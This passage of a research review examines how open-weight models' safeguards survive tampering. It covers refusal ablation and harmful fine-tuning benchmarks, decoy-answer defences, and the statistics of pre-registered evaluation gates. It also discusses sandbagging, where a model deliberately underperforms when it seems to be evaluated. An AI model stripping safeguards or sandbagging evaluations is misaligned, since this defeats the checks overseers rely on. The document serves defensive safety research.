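A test of the released version can miss most of the danger in a large model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software for measuring how much. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

D = accuracy × compliance

where accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model gets right and compliance is the share of weapons-related requests it answers. They multiply the two because a model is dangerous only if it both knows the answer and gives it. The safety gap is the difference between the attacked and clean states:

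safety gap = D_attacked − D_clean

The researchers measured this in Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning and by refusal ablation, but could only fine-tune the largest Llama. In both families, the gap widened as the models grew.

Among the Llama models, accuracy in biology rose from about 55% in the smallest to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, whereas the attacked ones answered up to 95%. If the smallest and largest models both reached 95%, their scores (accuracy multiplied by the share of requests answered) would be about 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards intact, both scored below 0.05. The gap between the scores with and without safeguards grows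 with model size because larger models know more, but tests of only the released version would miss this increase because the models refuse.

These scores are rough. A fully compliant model that only guessed would still score 0.25. A model may also be less accurate when someone asks for real help with a weapon than on the WMDP questions, in which case, Dombrowski and colleagues note, their measure would overstate the danger. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of the models' answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models. Refusal ablation caused almost no drop.

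None of the models had a defence against tampering, so the study measured what happens when developers rely on ordinary refusal training. At the time, the researchers found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

### Models that already exist

Those who favour trained defences can reply that neither position helps a developer who has already trained a capable model. Russinovich points out that filtering cannot protect a model after pre-training. The developer could start again with filtered data, but OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours. At $4 an hour, the price that Maiwald's group assumed, repeating that run would cost about $8.4 million. The decoy training in *Fool's Gold* took about 30 hours for one model.

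Unlearning can be applied to finished models, but attackers can reverse it more easily than other forms of knowledge removal. Worst-case testing can also be applied to them, but it only measures the danger. If a model fails, the developer can keep it on company servers or not deploy it. Supporters of such tests would say they are meant to inform that decision, but they don't help a developer who wants to publish the weights and needs to make the model safer first.

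However, the reply applies to fairly few models, because a trained defence also cannot help once the original weights are public. It could matter for a model that a developer has trained but not released, and that would be too dangerous to release without its safeguards.

In that situation the developer could add a trained defence and then run a worst-case test like OpenAI's on the defended model, with attackers who know how the defence works and have a similar budget. If the attackers still brought the model above the threshold, the defence would not justify releasing it.

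## Whether a result on one model or hazard carries over to another

A worst-case test gives a developer evidence about one model, but few developers publish such tests. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it with hostile fine-tuning before release. For other models, people have to judge a defence by how it performed on a different model, and often on a different hazard.

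### Twenty-one models under the same attacks

*TAMPERBENCH* is the broadest comparison so far. In it, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of the same Llama model, each with a different defence already added: TAR, ReFAT, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, or CRL, which extends circuit breakers.

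An attack can fail on a model because the attack's settings do not suit that model, so for eight of the nine attacks, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings on each model. They discarded any trial in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and kept the most harmful of the rest. A model's worst-case score is the highest StrongREJECT score that any of the nine attacks produced.

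Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters all scored between 0.86 and 0.90, so the model families barely differed. Larger models did no better in a preliminary test, where harmful fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. The weakness of ordinary refusal training therefore seems to carry over well from one model to another.

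Smaller effects carried over less reliably. In the Qwen3 family, post-training was associated with lower harmfulness after an attack. Qwen3-4B's harmfulness averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the version that had only been pre-trained, and the other Qwen3 sizes showed a similar pattern. In Llama 3, however, the post-trained models ended up more harmful than the pre-trained ones, clearly so at one billion parameters but only slightly at three and eight billion.

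The components of the StrongREJECT score suggest why. After the attacks, both 8B Llama models refused about 10% of the time, but the post-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Apparently, post-training had taught it to follow instructions well and the attack did not remove that skill. The post-trained Qwen3-4B refused more often than its pre-trained version (15% compared with 9%) and gave less convincing answers.

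A low score can also come from a lack of ability. The smallest pre-trained Qwen3 model averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks and the 8B model averaged 0.84. They refused at nearly the same rate, but the smallest model wrote worse answers. A defence tested on a small model could therefore look more effective than it is, unless researchers compare it with an undefended model of the same size.

### The same defence on different models

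Hossain's group also tested seven defences on three models: Llama-3-8B, its post-trained version Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Qwen3-8B. They used the settings each defence's designers had recommended for models of this size. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two. TAR's designers had run their main tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so their recipe may depend on some peculiarity of that model. But the effect was small, so it might also be little more than noise.

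The other six defences did no better. Four of them, including Booster, left the average within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The other two badly damaged the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, and attacks still made these models answer harmful requests.

The differences were bigger when the researchers used a much weaker attack, which was shorter and trained the model on mostly harmless data. This time they tuned the settings of two defences for each model. Booster cut the score after the attack to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Both models scored 0.56 after the attack without a defence, so a difference in their starting vulnerability cannot explain the gap. A simplified version of TAR cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

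When the researchers returned to the full-strength attack, every defended model reached at least 0.82. A strong attack can therefore hide differences by breaking every model, as happened to the six defended versions of Llama-3.1 in *A Few Steps Further*. The weak attack's results are more relevant to a developer worried only about accidental or half-hearted tampering, and they suggest testing the defence again on each new model.

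Attacks do not transfer perfectly either. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) applied several kinds of refusal ablation, under the same limits, to an older and a newer model in each of five pairs, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused. With methods that remove refusal directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. With a method that searches for an effective edit, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above.

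Much of this variation may be noise, because repeated runs of the same edit also differed. Only one increase, in the OLMo pair with the direction-based methods, clearly exceeded the differences between runs. In Google's Gemma pair, the newer model's safeguards seemed harder to remove with those methods, but the increase came from requests for malicious code, and the result reversed on the public collections of harmful requests. Young concludes that tests using only one pair, method or source of prompts can lead to opposite conclusions.

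These models had no special defence. But if a defended model resists a standard edit, the same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether the defence worked or the edit suited that model poorly.

### Decoy answers on eight models

The decoy experiments avoid part of this problem, because Russinovich accepted an attack only if it removed refusal and produced harmful answers. All eight models were trained with the same recipe and requests from the same pool, but each had its own decoys, written by the original version of that model after it had been attacked.

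The table gives the percentage of answers with fatal flaws after refusal ablation. The first three columns of figures come from the main test, on requests not used in training. Russinovich consulted those results when choosing which version of each defended model to keep. The confirmatory test used other requests that had played no part in that choice.

| Model (developer) | Defended | Undefended control | Difference (points) | Defended, confirmatory test (requests) |
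|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 20.2 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 22.5 (61) |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 50.8 | 13.0 | 37.8 | 51.5 (65) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba) | 65.4 | 6.9 | 58.5 | 70.0 (30) |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 89.9 | 18.6 | 71.3 | 92.6 (50) |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 51.1 | 9.8 | 41.2 | 52.3 (100) |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 72.6 | 45.2 | 27.4 | 63.2 (100) |
| gemma-4-31B (Google) | 85.7 | 1.8 | 83.9 | 78.7 (100) |
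| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 61.7 | 6.4 | 55.3 | 57.9 (70) |

Seven of the models passed. Qwen3.5-9B failed because its rate was about half the required 40%, and only 6.6 points above the control's. On the other models the difference ranged from 27.4 to 83.9 points, so a developer who knew only that the defence worked on one model would have little idea how well it would work on another.

The confirmatory test gives no sign that Russinovich's way of choosing versions generally inflated the results. The rate of fatal errors with the defence rose on five models and fell on three, each time by less than ten points. The largest fall was on gpt-oss-20b, where the defended model's advantage over the undefended control shrank from 27.4 points to 13.5. This happened because the defended model made fewer fatal errors on the new requests and the undefended model made more, with errors in about half of its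 answers. The 95% interval for the original difference ran from 11.9 to 42.9 points, so the two results are compatible, but the true effect could be fairly small.

Even without the defence training, gpt-oss-20b would have met the 40% pass mark, because its answers already contained so many errors. The defended model's difference from the control is therefore much better evidence about the defence than the fact that it passed.

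Russinovich also took requests from two public benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, in categories close to CBRNE, and looked only at answers that an automatic judge found reasonably compliant and convincing. Among these answers, fatal flaws were more common in the defended version of every model, by between 15 and 87 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b again had the smallest increases and gemma-4-31B the largest, which makes it less likely that the differences between models came from the choice of requests.

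Models with similar pass results can differ in how much an attacker recovers by combining many answers. Combining 64 answers to the same request produced a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of requests with the defended Qwen3-14B, 25% with gemma-4-31B and 62.5% with Qwen3.5-27B. Each figure rests on only 24 requests, but the gap between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.5-27B is very large. Russinovich accepts that for Qwen3.5-27B the defence only makes individual answers less reliable. This measure could not be used for gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.5-Air or Qwen3.8-27B, because even their undefended versions failed the check that the measure worked.

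The defence's side effects also differed between models. In a test of harmless questions about laboratory protocols, it left Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B unchanged, but the defended gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong answers about five percentage points more often than the original, even without an attack. Of the models that passed, gpt-oss-20b was the one where the defence achieved least and damaged ordinary answers most.

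### What might explain the differences

The amount of training is one possible cause. The Qwen3.5-9B model tested had completed only the first stage, whereas Qwen3-14B had four further rounds of preference training and Qwen3.5-122B had three. The 9B model's fatal-flaw rate is low, but not unusually so for a model at that stage, so it may be due more to stopping early than to the model's small size.

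However, the stopping rules determined the amount of training, and a model that triggers one of them early may be genuinely harder to defend. Giving every model the same number of rounds would separate the two explanations better, but some of the resulting models might refuse too much to be worth releasing.

The attacks also differed between models, because Russinovich used the strongest acceptable one found for each. This is a sensible way to imitate a determined attacker, but it makes the models harder to compare. Some attacks might damage a model's knowledge as well as removing refusal, which would add errors that the defence did not cause. Comparing each defended model with its attacked original accounts for some of this, but not for any difference in how the attacks interact with the defence.

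Differences in baseline error affect the comparison as well. A defence can't add many fatal flaws to a model whose answers are already full of them. If u is the undefended control's fatal-flaw rate and d is the defended model's, the share of otherwise usable answers that the defence spoils is roughly

s = (d − u) / (1 − u)

This assumes that the defence never turns a flawed answer into a usable one. In the main test, s was 85% for gemma-4-31B, 50% for gpt-oss-20b and 43% for Qwen3.5-27B. By this measure, the defence worked slightly better on gpt-oss-20b than on Qwen3.5-27B, although the difference in percentage points was smaller for gpt-oss-20b. But in the confirmatory test, s for gpt-oss-20b was only about 27%, so its high baseline does not fully explain the weak result.

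A high baseline may also mean that a model has little dangerous ability to begin with. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of medium-sized open-weight models, describes an extreme case. The developers removed refusal from the models and asked them for help with CBRNE weapons. The answers looked realistic, but none of those examined contained enough information to build a weapon at home or added anything to what is on the web. A decoy defence on such a model might score very well on fatal flaws without making anyone safer, because the undefended answers would fail too.

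Fatal-flaw rates in the three Qwen3.5 models rise with size, from 20.2% at 9 billion parameters to 50.8% at 27 billion and 65.4% at 122 billion, but Russinovich says that these results do not provide a scaling law. Such a law, a formula that predicts how a result changes with size, would let developers test a defence on small models before training an expensive one. The three models had different amounts of preference training and were tested against different attacks, so only their shared first stage offers a controlled comparison.

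The rise with size is also no longer steady if the models are ranked by the parameters they use at a time, because Qwen3.5-122B uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion, fewer than the 27B model uses. Outside that series, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-31B both had higher rates than the 122B model.

The evidence is better for transfer between closely related models. Qwen3.8-27B, the successor to Qwen3.5-27B, came out after the recipe and test set were frozen. Its fatal-flaw rate in the main test was 51.1%, close to its predecessor's 50.8%. A developer might reasonably expect a defence to behave similarly on the next version of the same model, though one pair cannot show how often it would.

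Most of the more demanding experiments, including the harmless-marker experiment and the attacks by further training, used only Qwen3-14B. So did a test with reworded requests, which produced fatal flaws 84.1% of the time. Qwen3-14B had the highest fatal-flaw rate of the eight models, and the defence may be easier to undo on models where it was initially weaker.

### What seven passes in eight can support

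If the eight models were a random sample of all the models that developers might want to defend, seven passes would give an estimate of 87.5% for p, the share of all those models on which the defence would pass. But a sample this small is compatible with a wide range of values for p. The exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes any value of p for which the probability of seven or more passes, or of seven or fewer, is below 2.5%.

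The lower limit is the value at which seven or more passes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

8p⁷(1 − p) + p⁸ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.47

The upper limit is the value at which seven or fewer passes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁸ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.997

The defence might therefore fail on slightly more than half of all models, or on almost none.

The real uncertainty is greater because the models were not a random sample. Five of the eight come from Alibaba and probably share much of their training data and technique, so they provide less information than five unrelated models would. The other three each come from a different developer, and all three passed. The lower limit for three passes in three is about 0.29 (the solution to p³ = 0.025). Qwen3.8-27B is the fairest single test of the frozen recipe, but the lower limit for a single pass is only 0.025.

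The sample also leaves out some important kinds of model. Before the defence training, every model had to pass a screening, which checked that its attacked version gave enough correct hazardous information. The test needed this screening to be meaningful, but the results therefore do not apply to models like Apertus. The sample also lacks the very large models for which defences matter most. The largest model tested had 122 billion parameters, while the two open-weight models that Russinovich names as approaching the strongest proprietary ones have 753 billion and 2.8 trillion.

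Refusal ablation works on many model families, and the decoy training ties the new behaviour to the change that ablation makes. If the same change happens inside most models, eight results could reasonably justify more confidence than the interval alone would. However, the direct evidence for this mechanism comes from a harmless marker in one model. The eight results also vary widely, which shows that the mechanism's strength varies even if the mechanism is common.

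### Carrying a defence to a new kind of harm

The main decoy tests covered only chemical and biological hazards, so applying the results to the other three hazards means assuming that they carry over. Researchers can easily overestimate this kind of transfer, as representation noising shows. Rosati and colleagues attacked models using five categories of harm left out of the defence training. The strongest version of the attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score to between 0.74 and 0.80, while the defended model's score stayed at or below 0.14.

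Despite this apparently excellent transfer between hazards, the defence could fail when the questions came from a collection other than BeaverTails. The model may have learned to resist training on text that resembles BeaverTails, whatever the subject. Holding out one category from a data set is therefore not enough to show that a defence will protect against a new hazard.

Training against one problem can make another worse. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), researchers trained Gemma-3-27B to behave consistently under different kinds of pressure. One method, applied only to jailbreaks, also made the model much less likely to flatter users. When applied to expressions of frustration, the same method raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. These results concern general behaviours, not weapon hazards, but they give developers reason to check whether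 a defence against one hazard makes the model less safe on others, as well as whether it helps.

A method can also do well on one hazard and poorly on another even when the developer prepares it for both, as TAR did in chemistry and biology.

Russinovich found more encouraging signs for decoys. One test used 200 requests for help with harmful tasks that did not involve CBRN weapons, taken from *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. After refusal ablation, 41% of the defended Qwen3-14B's answers had fatal flaws, compared with 8% for the undefended model. On a corrected measure, limited to answers the defence was meant to affect, the rates were 84% and 21%. Many of the flawed answers were to requests unlike those in the training pool.

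The remaining StrongREJECT and HarmBench categories gave a similar result across all eight models. Among answers that looked convincing, fatal flaws were 7 to 56 percentage points more common in the defended versions. Requests for persuasive writing were an exception, with little change. In Russinovich's explanation, a model trained on chemical and biological decoys seems to learn to get some step or detail wrong. It can apply that habit to almost any set of instructions, but not to propaganda, which has no steps to get wrong.

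### Radiological, nuclear and explosive requests

If this explanation is right, decoys should also appear when someone asks for instructions for a radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon. Russinovich ran two tests that included such requests, but neither can confirm it.

The first used 50 requests from *AILuminate*'s category for indiscriminate weapons, which includes all five CBRNE hazards. On the six models tested, the share of answers with fatal flaws ranged from 25% to 72% with the defence and from 2% to 20% without it. On gemma-4-31B, some of the flawed answers were to requests outside the range of the training pool, which is evidence of some transfer. But Russinovich did not report the hazards separately, so a good overall result could have come mostly from the chemical and biological requests.

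Even a separate count for each hazard would have left a lot of uncertainty. If the 50 requests were divided equally, each hazard would have ten. If the answers to all ten had fatal flaws, the 95% interval for the rate of such flaws would still extend down to about 69%, using the same method as for the eight models. Any answers without such flaws would lower that limit further.

The other test used 179 CBRNE requests from FORTRESS, a benchmark written by experts. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) used a nearly identical selection, which covered all five hazards. FORTRESS has the widest coverage of any test in the decoy study, but its scores depend on whether an answer contains certain content, not on whether that content is correct. The defence did not change the scores of any of the six models tested. To check whether the scoring was the reason,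 Russinovich falsified details in 24 high-scoring answers, and none lost credit. FORTRESS scores therefore can't be used to distinguish decoys from real help on any hazard.

Russinovich drew the training requests from public safety benchmarks, and at least one request was about an explosive device. A good result on explosives would therefore not be a clean example of transfer to a hazard absent from training. It might still be useful to a developer, who would probably train on all five hazards anyway.

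Results may also differ between hazards, because decoys cover only requests that the original model refuses, and refusal training does not protect against every hazard equally. Kumar and colleagues at the security company Enkrypt AI used prompting alone to try to get ten commercial models to answer dangerous requests. The median success rate was 71.3% for chemical weapons, 65.7% for biological, 58.2% for radiological and 55.1% for nuclear. These rates show that a model can be better guarded against one hazard than another, but they combine plain requests with jailbreaks, so they do not show exactly how many requests decoy training would miss.

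Giving an attacker a wrong answer as a decoy may also be more useful for some hazards than for others. The argument for decoys depends on how hard it is to find out that an answer is wrong, which may not be the same for all five hazards. Lack of information is also a smaller obstacle for some weapons than for others. The developers of Apertus left biological and nuclear weapons out of their tests because they judged that a moderately sophisticated attacker working at home could not get the necessary equipment or components. A decoy for such a weapon might mislead an attacker who was unlikely to succeed anyway, whereas the correctness of the answer could matter much more for a hazard with fewer practical obstacles.

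Kumar and colleagues complain that evaluations in general concentrate on biology and neglect the other hazards. To fill this gap for decoys, researchers would need enough requests about each hazard to report its fatal-flaw rate separately, alongside the rate for an undefended control. They would also need judges who know each subject well enough to recognise a fatal error, since someone who can spot mistakes in biology may be little help with nuclear engineering.

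## How evaluation gates fixed in advance are applied

Seven of the eight decoy-trained models passed, but that count depends on the pass mark. Russinovich required fatal flaws in 40% of answers. If the mark had been 20%, Qwen3.5-9B would have passed too, with 20.2%. The count is therefore informative only if Russinovich chose the mark before seeing the results.

An evaluation gate is a numerical condition that a model or defence must meet to pass. A gate is pre-registered if the researchers wrote it down before taking the measurement it applies to. Medical researchers have long done this for clinical trials, usually in a public register.

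### What pre-registration prevents

Without pre-registration, a researcher can move the pass mark after seeing the result. They may do this in good faith, because once the score is 20.2%, it is easy to think of a good reason to set the mark at 20%.

A researcher can also measure many things and report the most flattering result. If a defence has no effect, but each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of making it look successful, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In the decoy experiments on Qwen3.5-27B, half of single answers had fatal flaws, which makes the defence look successful, but an attacker who combined 64 answers still got a fully correct procedure for 62.5% of requests. Researchers who pre-register an evaluation choose which of these measures will decide the verdict before they see the results.

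An evaluation gate that an undefended model already meets, or that measures the wrong thing, is a poor test of a defence even if it was fixed in advance.

Pre-registration is most convincing when outsiders can check the dates. Russinovich kept a record in which each rule appears before the measurements it governs. The protocol allowed dated amendments, so "registered" refers to when a rule was written and does not mean that it never changed. The paper names no independent public registry for this record. Russinovich promises to release the code, the numerical verdicts and the lists of test requests, but the appendix says their location is not yet final. Outsiders could use these materials to recalculate the statistics, but they could not judge the answers again because the text stays private.

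Dated amendments are reasonable in a long project, since some problems appear only once the work has begun. But they weaken the guarantee of fixing gates in advance when researchers test models one after another, because a rule written before the fifth model's test can still reflect what they learned from the first four. This is less of a concern for Qwen3.8-27B than for the other models, because it came out after the recipe and test set were frozen.

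### The gates in order

A defence can pass only if the attack used to test it has passed first. Russinovich accepted an attack only if the attacked model refused no more than 20% of a held-out set of harmful requests and produced broken text no more than 25% of the time. A judge also had to find that the model was really complying. On several newer models, an attack removed the usual refusal wording but the answers remained evasive, so a program that only searched for refusal phrases would have counted the attack as successful.

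If an attack fell short, the rules required a search for a stronger one, and the failure never counted in the defence's favour. But Russinovich carried out the search, so the rules do not guarantee that the search found the strongest attack.

Each defended model then had to meet four conditions:

1. In the attacked state, at least 0.40 (40%) of its answers to hazardous requests have fatal flaws.
2. In the clean state, it refuses at least 0.85 of hazardous requests.
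3. In the clean state, it denies help with harmless requests more often than the original by no more than 0.10, or ten percentage points.
4. In the clean state, it loses no more than 2 percentage points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

The first condition tests whether the defence works, and the others limit its side effects. A model that answered every request with confident nonsense would pass the first and fail the others, while an unmodified model should do the opposite.

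The table shows how the eight defended models did on the three clean-state gates.

| Model | Refusal of hazardous requests | Rise in denial of harmless requests | Mathematics score, original and defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Required* | *at least 0.85* | *at most 0.10* | *loss of at most 2 points* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.997 | 0.066 | 90 and 91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.000 | 0.092 | 88 and 92 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.997 | 0.085 | 97.2 and 96.2 |
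| Qwen3-14B | 1.000 | 0.031 | 93 and 93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.000 | 0.085 | 90 and 93 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.000 | 0.006 | 94.2 and 93.6 |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.000 | 0.016 | 98 and 98 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.912 | 0.015 | 93.6 and 93.0 |

The refusal gate was easy to pass, because a model that had refused every hazardous request could start answering 15 in every 100 and still meet it. None of the defended models came near the limit. GLM-4.5-Air scored lowest, mainly because its refusal rate was only 0.931 before defence training. The gate on harmless requests was harder to pass. Three models ended within 0.015 of its limit, and training on some models had to stop because of it while the decoys were still becoming more common.

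### A gate that an undefended model passes

The undefended gpt-oss-20b would have passed the 0.40 gate, with a fatal-flaw rate of 0.452 after an attack. It would also have passed the other three, because comparing the model with itself shows no loss and it refused nearly all the hazardous requests. A defence that did nothing would therefore have received a full pass on this model, as would one that made the attacked model's answers slightly more reliable.

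The same gate can be too strict for a model that makes few errors without a defence. The undefended gemma-4-31B had fatal flaws in only 0.018 of its answers. A defence that raised this to 0.35 would have failed the gate, even though it would have added more flawed answers than the actual defence added on gpt-oss-20b.

Both problems arise because the gate is absolute, meaning that it depends only on the defended model's result. A relative gate would require a minimum difference from the undefended control. If that minimum had been 20 percentage points, gpt-oss-20b would have passed in the main test, with a difference of 27.4, and failed in the confirmatory test, with 13.5. The other verdicts in the main test would have stayed the same. Russinovich measures the control and reports the difference, but the 0.40 mark does not take it into account.

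An absolute gate is useful because an attacker deciding whether to trust a model cares how often its answers are wrong, whatever the cause. On gpt-oss-20b, the gate supports a claim about how unreliable the attacked model is, but provides no evidence that the defence caused the unreliability. Combining a minimum rate with a minimum difference would test both claims.

### A narrow pass with an earlier version

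Training saves a checkpoint, or version of the model, after each round. On Qwen3.5-122B, the fourth round of preference training produced the highest fatal-flaw rate, but denial of harmless requests rose by 0.118. Because this exceeded the limit, the rules required excluding the checkpoint and ending the training. Russinovich used the third-round checkpoint instead. In a larger test of harmless requests, the rise in denial for that checkpoint was 0.085, with a 95% interval from 0.059 to 0.111.

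The rules already covered what to do when a round failed, so going back to the third-round checkpoint was different from retrying until a model passed, though it may look similar. Going back also meant accepting fewer decoys. In this case the gate prevented a researcher from keeping the most impressive result when it was worse for ordinary users.

The interval is a bigger concern because its upper end is above the limit, and the gate uses only the best estimate. If the true rise were exactly 0.10, a test of this precision would still give 0.085 or less about 13% of the time. The estimate for the third-round checkpoint also changed between tests, from 0.061 in the ordinary evaluation to 0.085 in the larger one. That difference of 0.024 is more than the remaining distance to the limit.

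A stricter gate would require the whole interval to be below 0.10. Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air would pass easily, with upper limits of 0.034 and 0.033. Qwen3.5-122B would fail, and so would Qwen3.8-27B, whose interval runs from 0.058 to 0.112. At most five of the eight models would then have passed overall, instead of seven. Russinovich acknowledges that the two Qwen results pass on the estimate alone. However, the stricter gate could reject a harmless defence because the test was too small.

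### A two-point limit and a hundred questions

The mathematics test for gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B had only 100 questions, so each question is worth one percentage point. The gate therefore depends on whether the defended model gets at least three fewer questions right than the original.

The standard error shows how much such a difference varies by chance. If p₀ and p₁ are the shares of questions that the original and defended models answer correctly, and n is the number of questions, then for two independent tests

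SE = √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

For Qwen3.8-27B, p₀ is 0.90, p₁ is 0.93 and n is 100, which gives a standard error of about 3.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the apparent gain of 3 points is compatible with anything from a loss of nearly 5 points to a gain of nearly 11. The test is far too imprecise for a gate of 2 points.

If the original model answers 90% of questions correctly, a defence that really lowered accuracy by 5 points would pass the test about 30% of the time, and one that didn't lower it at all would fail about 28% of the time. The test would need about 1,700 questions to bring the margin of error down to 2 points.

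Russinovich used 500 questions for Qwen3.5-122B and GLM-4.5-Air, which reduces the uncertainty but is still too few to measure a small loss precisely. Qwen3.5-122B lost 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the true loss could be as high as 3.2 points.

These calculations probably overstate the uncertainty. The formula assumes that the two models' results are unrelated, whereas both versions of each model took the test under the same fixed configuration and are likely to find the same questions hard. For such a paired test, what matters is how many questions only one version answered correctly. If b is the number that only the original got right and c the number that only the defended version got right, the standard error is

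SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

If Qwen3.8-27B lost two questions and gained five, its standard error would be 2.6 points instead of 3.9, which is still larger than the 2-point limit. The mathematics gate can detect a defence that seriously damages a model, but a pass does not show that the true loss was under 2 points.

### Choosing a checkpoint and testing it once

Russinovich chose each model's final checkpoint after training, by applying a rule set in advance to the results. The rule selected the checkpoint with the highest fatal-flaw rate among those that passed the larger test of harmless requests. The candidates could include blends of two successive rounds, and each had to be tested against a new attack.

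Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to give an overestimate. Suppose four checkpoints all have a true fatal-flaw rate of 0.60, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.034, about the same as in the Qwen3.5-122B test. If the errors were independent, the highest score would average about 0.635. In practice the overestimate would be smaller, because the checkpoints answer the same requests and an unusually easy set would affect all their scores.

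The confirmatory test guards against this, as long as researchers score it only once, after training and selection have finished. If they disliked the result, changed the model and scored it again, the test would become part of the selection. For most models, Russinovich had set aside a frozen set of requests for this test. None remained for gpt-oss-20b and only 17 for gemma-4-31B, so those models were tested on 100 requests that had not been assigned to any earlier use.

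Each of the eight models got the same result against the 0.40 gate in the confirmatory test as in the main test. Sampling error also seems unlikely to have changed which models passed the main test. Of those that passed, Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest rate, at 50.8%, and its 95% interval started at 43.6%. The interval for Qwen3.5-9B, which failed, ended at 25.8%.

The confirmatory test does not cover the other gates. The figure of 0.085 for denial of harmless requests on Qwen3.5-122B came from a test used to help decide which checkpoint was eligible. A checkpoint that narrowly passes such a test may have been slightly lucky, which is another reason to treat that pass with caution.

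### Acceptance Cards

The decoy gates are fairly lenient about uncertainty. *Acceptance Cards* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) sets a stricter standard, although it studies a different problem: models that behave one way when a prompt looks like a test and another way in ordinary use. One example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse when it appears to be under evaluation. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and did not involve CBRNE hazards, so the results are not evidence of whether decoys work. The paper is useful here as an example of how to set a gate.

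Konrad and colleagues define the gap between the two kinds of behaviour as

gap = r_D − r_E

where r_D is the model's score on prompts that look like ordinary use and r_E its score on prompts that look like an evaluation. A defence is a change to the fine-tuning that is supposed to make the gap smaller. To receive a full pass, it must satisfy four diagnostics.

The first gate tests whether the reduction could be due to chance. The researchers ask the model 48 questions, each in 20 wordings, and the whole 95% interval for the change in the gap must be below zero. They treat all the wordings of a question as one group, because a model that gets one right will often get the others right. Treating the 960 answers as independent made the interval about half as wide in one case, which would have made some weak results look reliable.

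In the second diagnostic, the gap must also shrink by a clear margin on questions about subjects absent from training. The third tests whether the changes to the model's weights fit the designers' explanation of the defence. The fourth applies the same recipe to a second behaviour, such as flattery, and requires a similar reduction.

None of the 46 cells in the audit passed all four diagnostics. Each cell is a combination of model, training recipe and task, and some were undefended baselines. The result is limited evidence against the defences, because only one cell, a published defence called SafeLoRA, had a score on all four diagnostics. Neither a failed nor a missing diagnostic counts as a pass, but Konrad and colleagues distinguish the two, since only a failure is evidence against a defence.

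A modified training method called AC-AdamW came closest to a full pass. It reduced the gap by 15.6 points on the original questions, but by only 5.2 points on new subjects, short of the required 7.4. It also lowered the model's accuracy in ordinary use by 11.9 points. The researchers could not score it on the fourth diagnostic because the undefended model scored zero on one half of the comparison.

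SafeLoRA failed all four diagnostics on a strict reading, but its failure on the last one shows how a gate can produce a strange result. It reduced the gap by 2.7 points on the main task and by 30.0 points on the second, which most people would call good transfer. It failed because the rule requires the two reductions to be similar, and they differed by 27.3 points. The rule makes some sense if the aim is to show that one mechanism produced both effects, but a user who only wants the defence to work elsewhere would have no reason to reject SafeLoRA over this difference. SafeLoRA still would not have passed every diagnostic without this rule, because it also failed to show a reliable reduction on the main task.

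The thresholds are also open to argument. For their diagnostic on weights, Konrad and colleagues set the boundary between two types of change at 0.6. They justify this value by how the measure works and by the fact that it falls between two clusters in their results. The second reason is weaker, because a boundary chosen after seeing the data will tend to suit those data. To address this, they varied the boundary between 0.5 and 0.7. A few individual verdicts changed, but not those for AC-AdamW or SafeLoRA. Other researchers could use the same check when a threshold has no obvious correct value, whether or not they pre-registered it.

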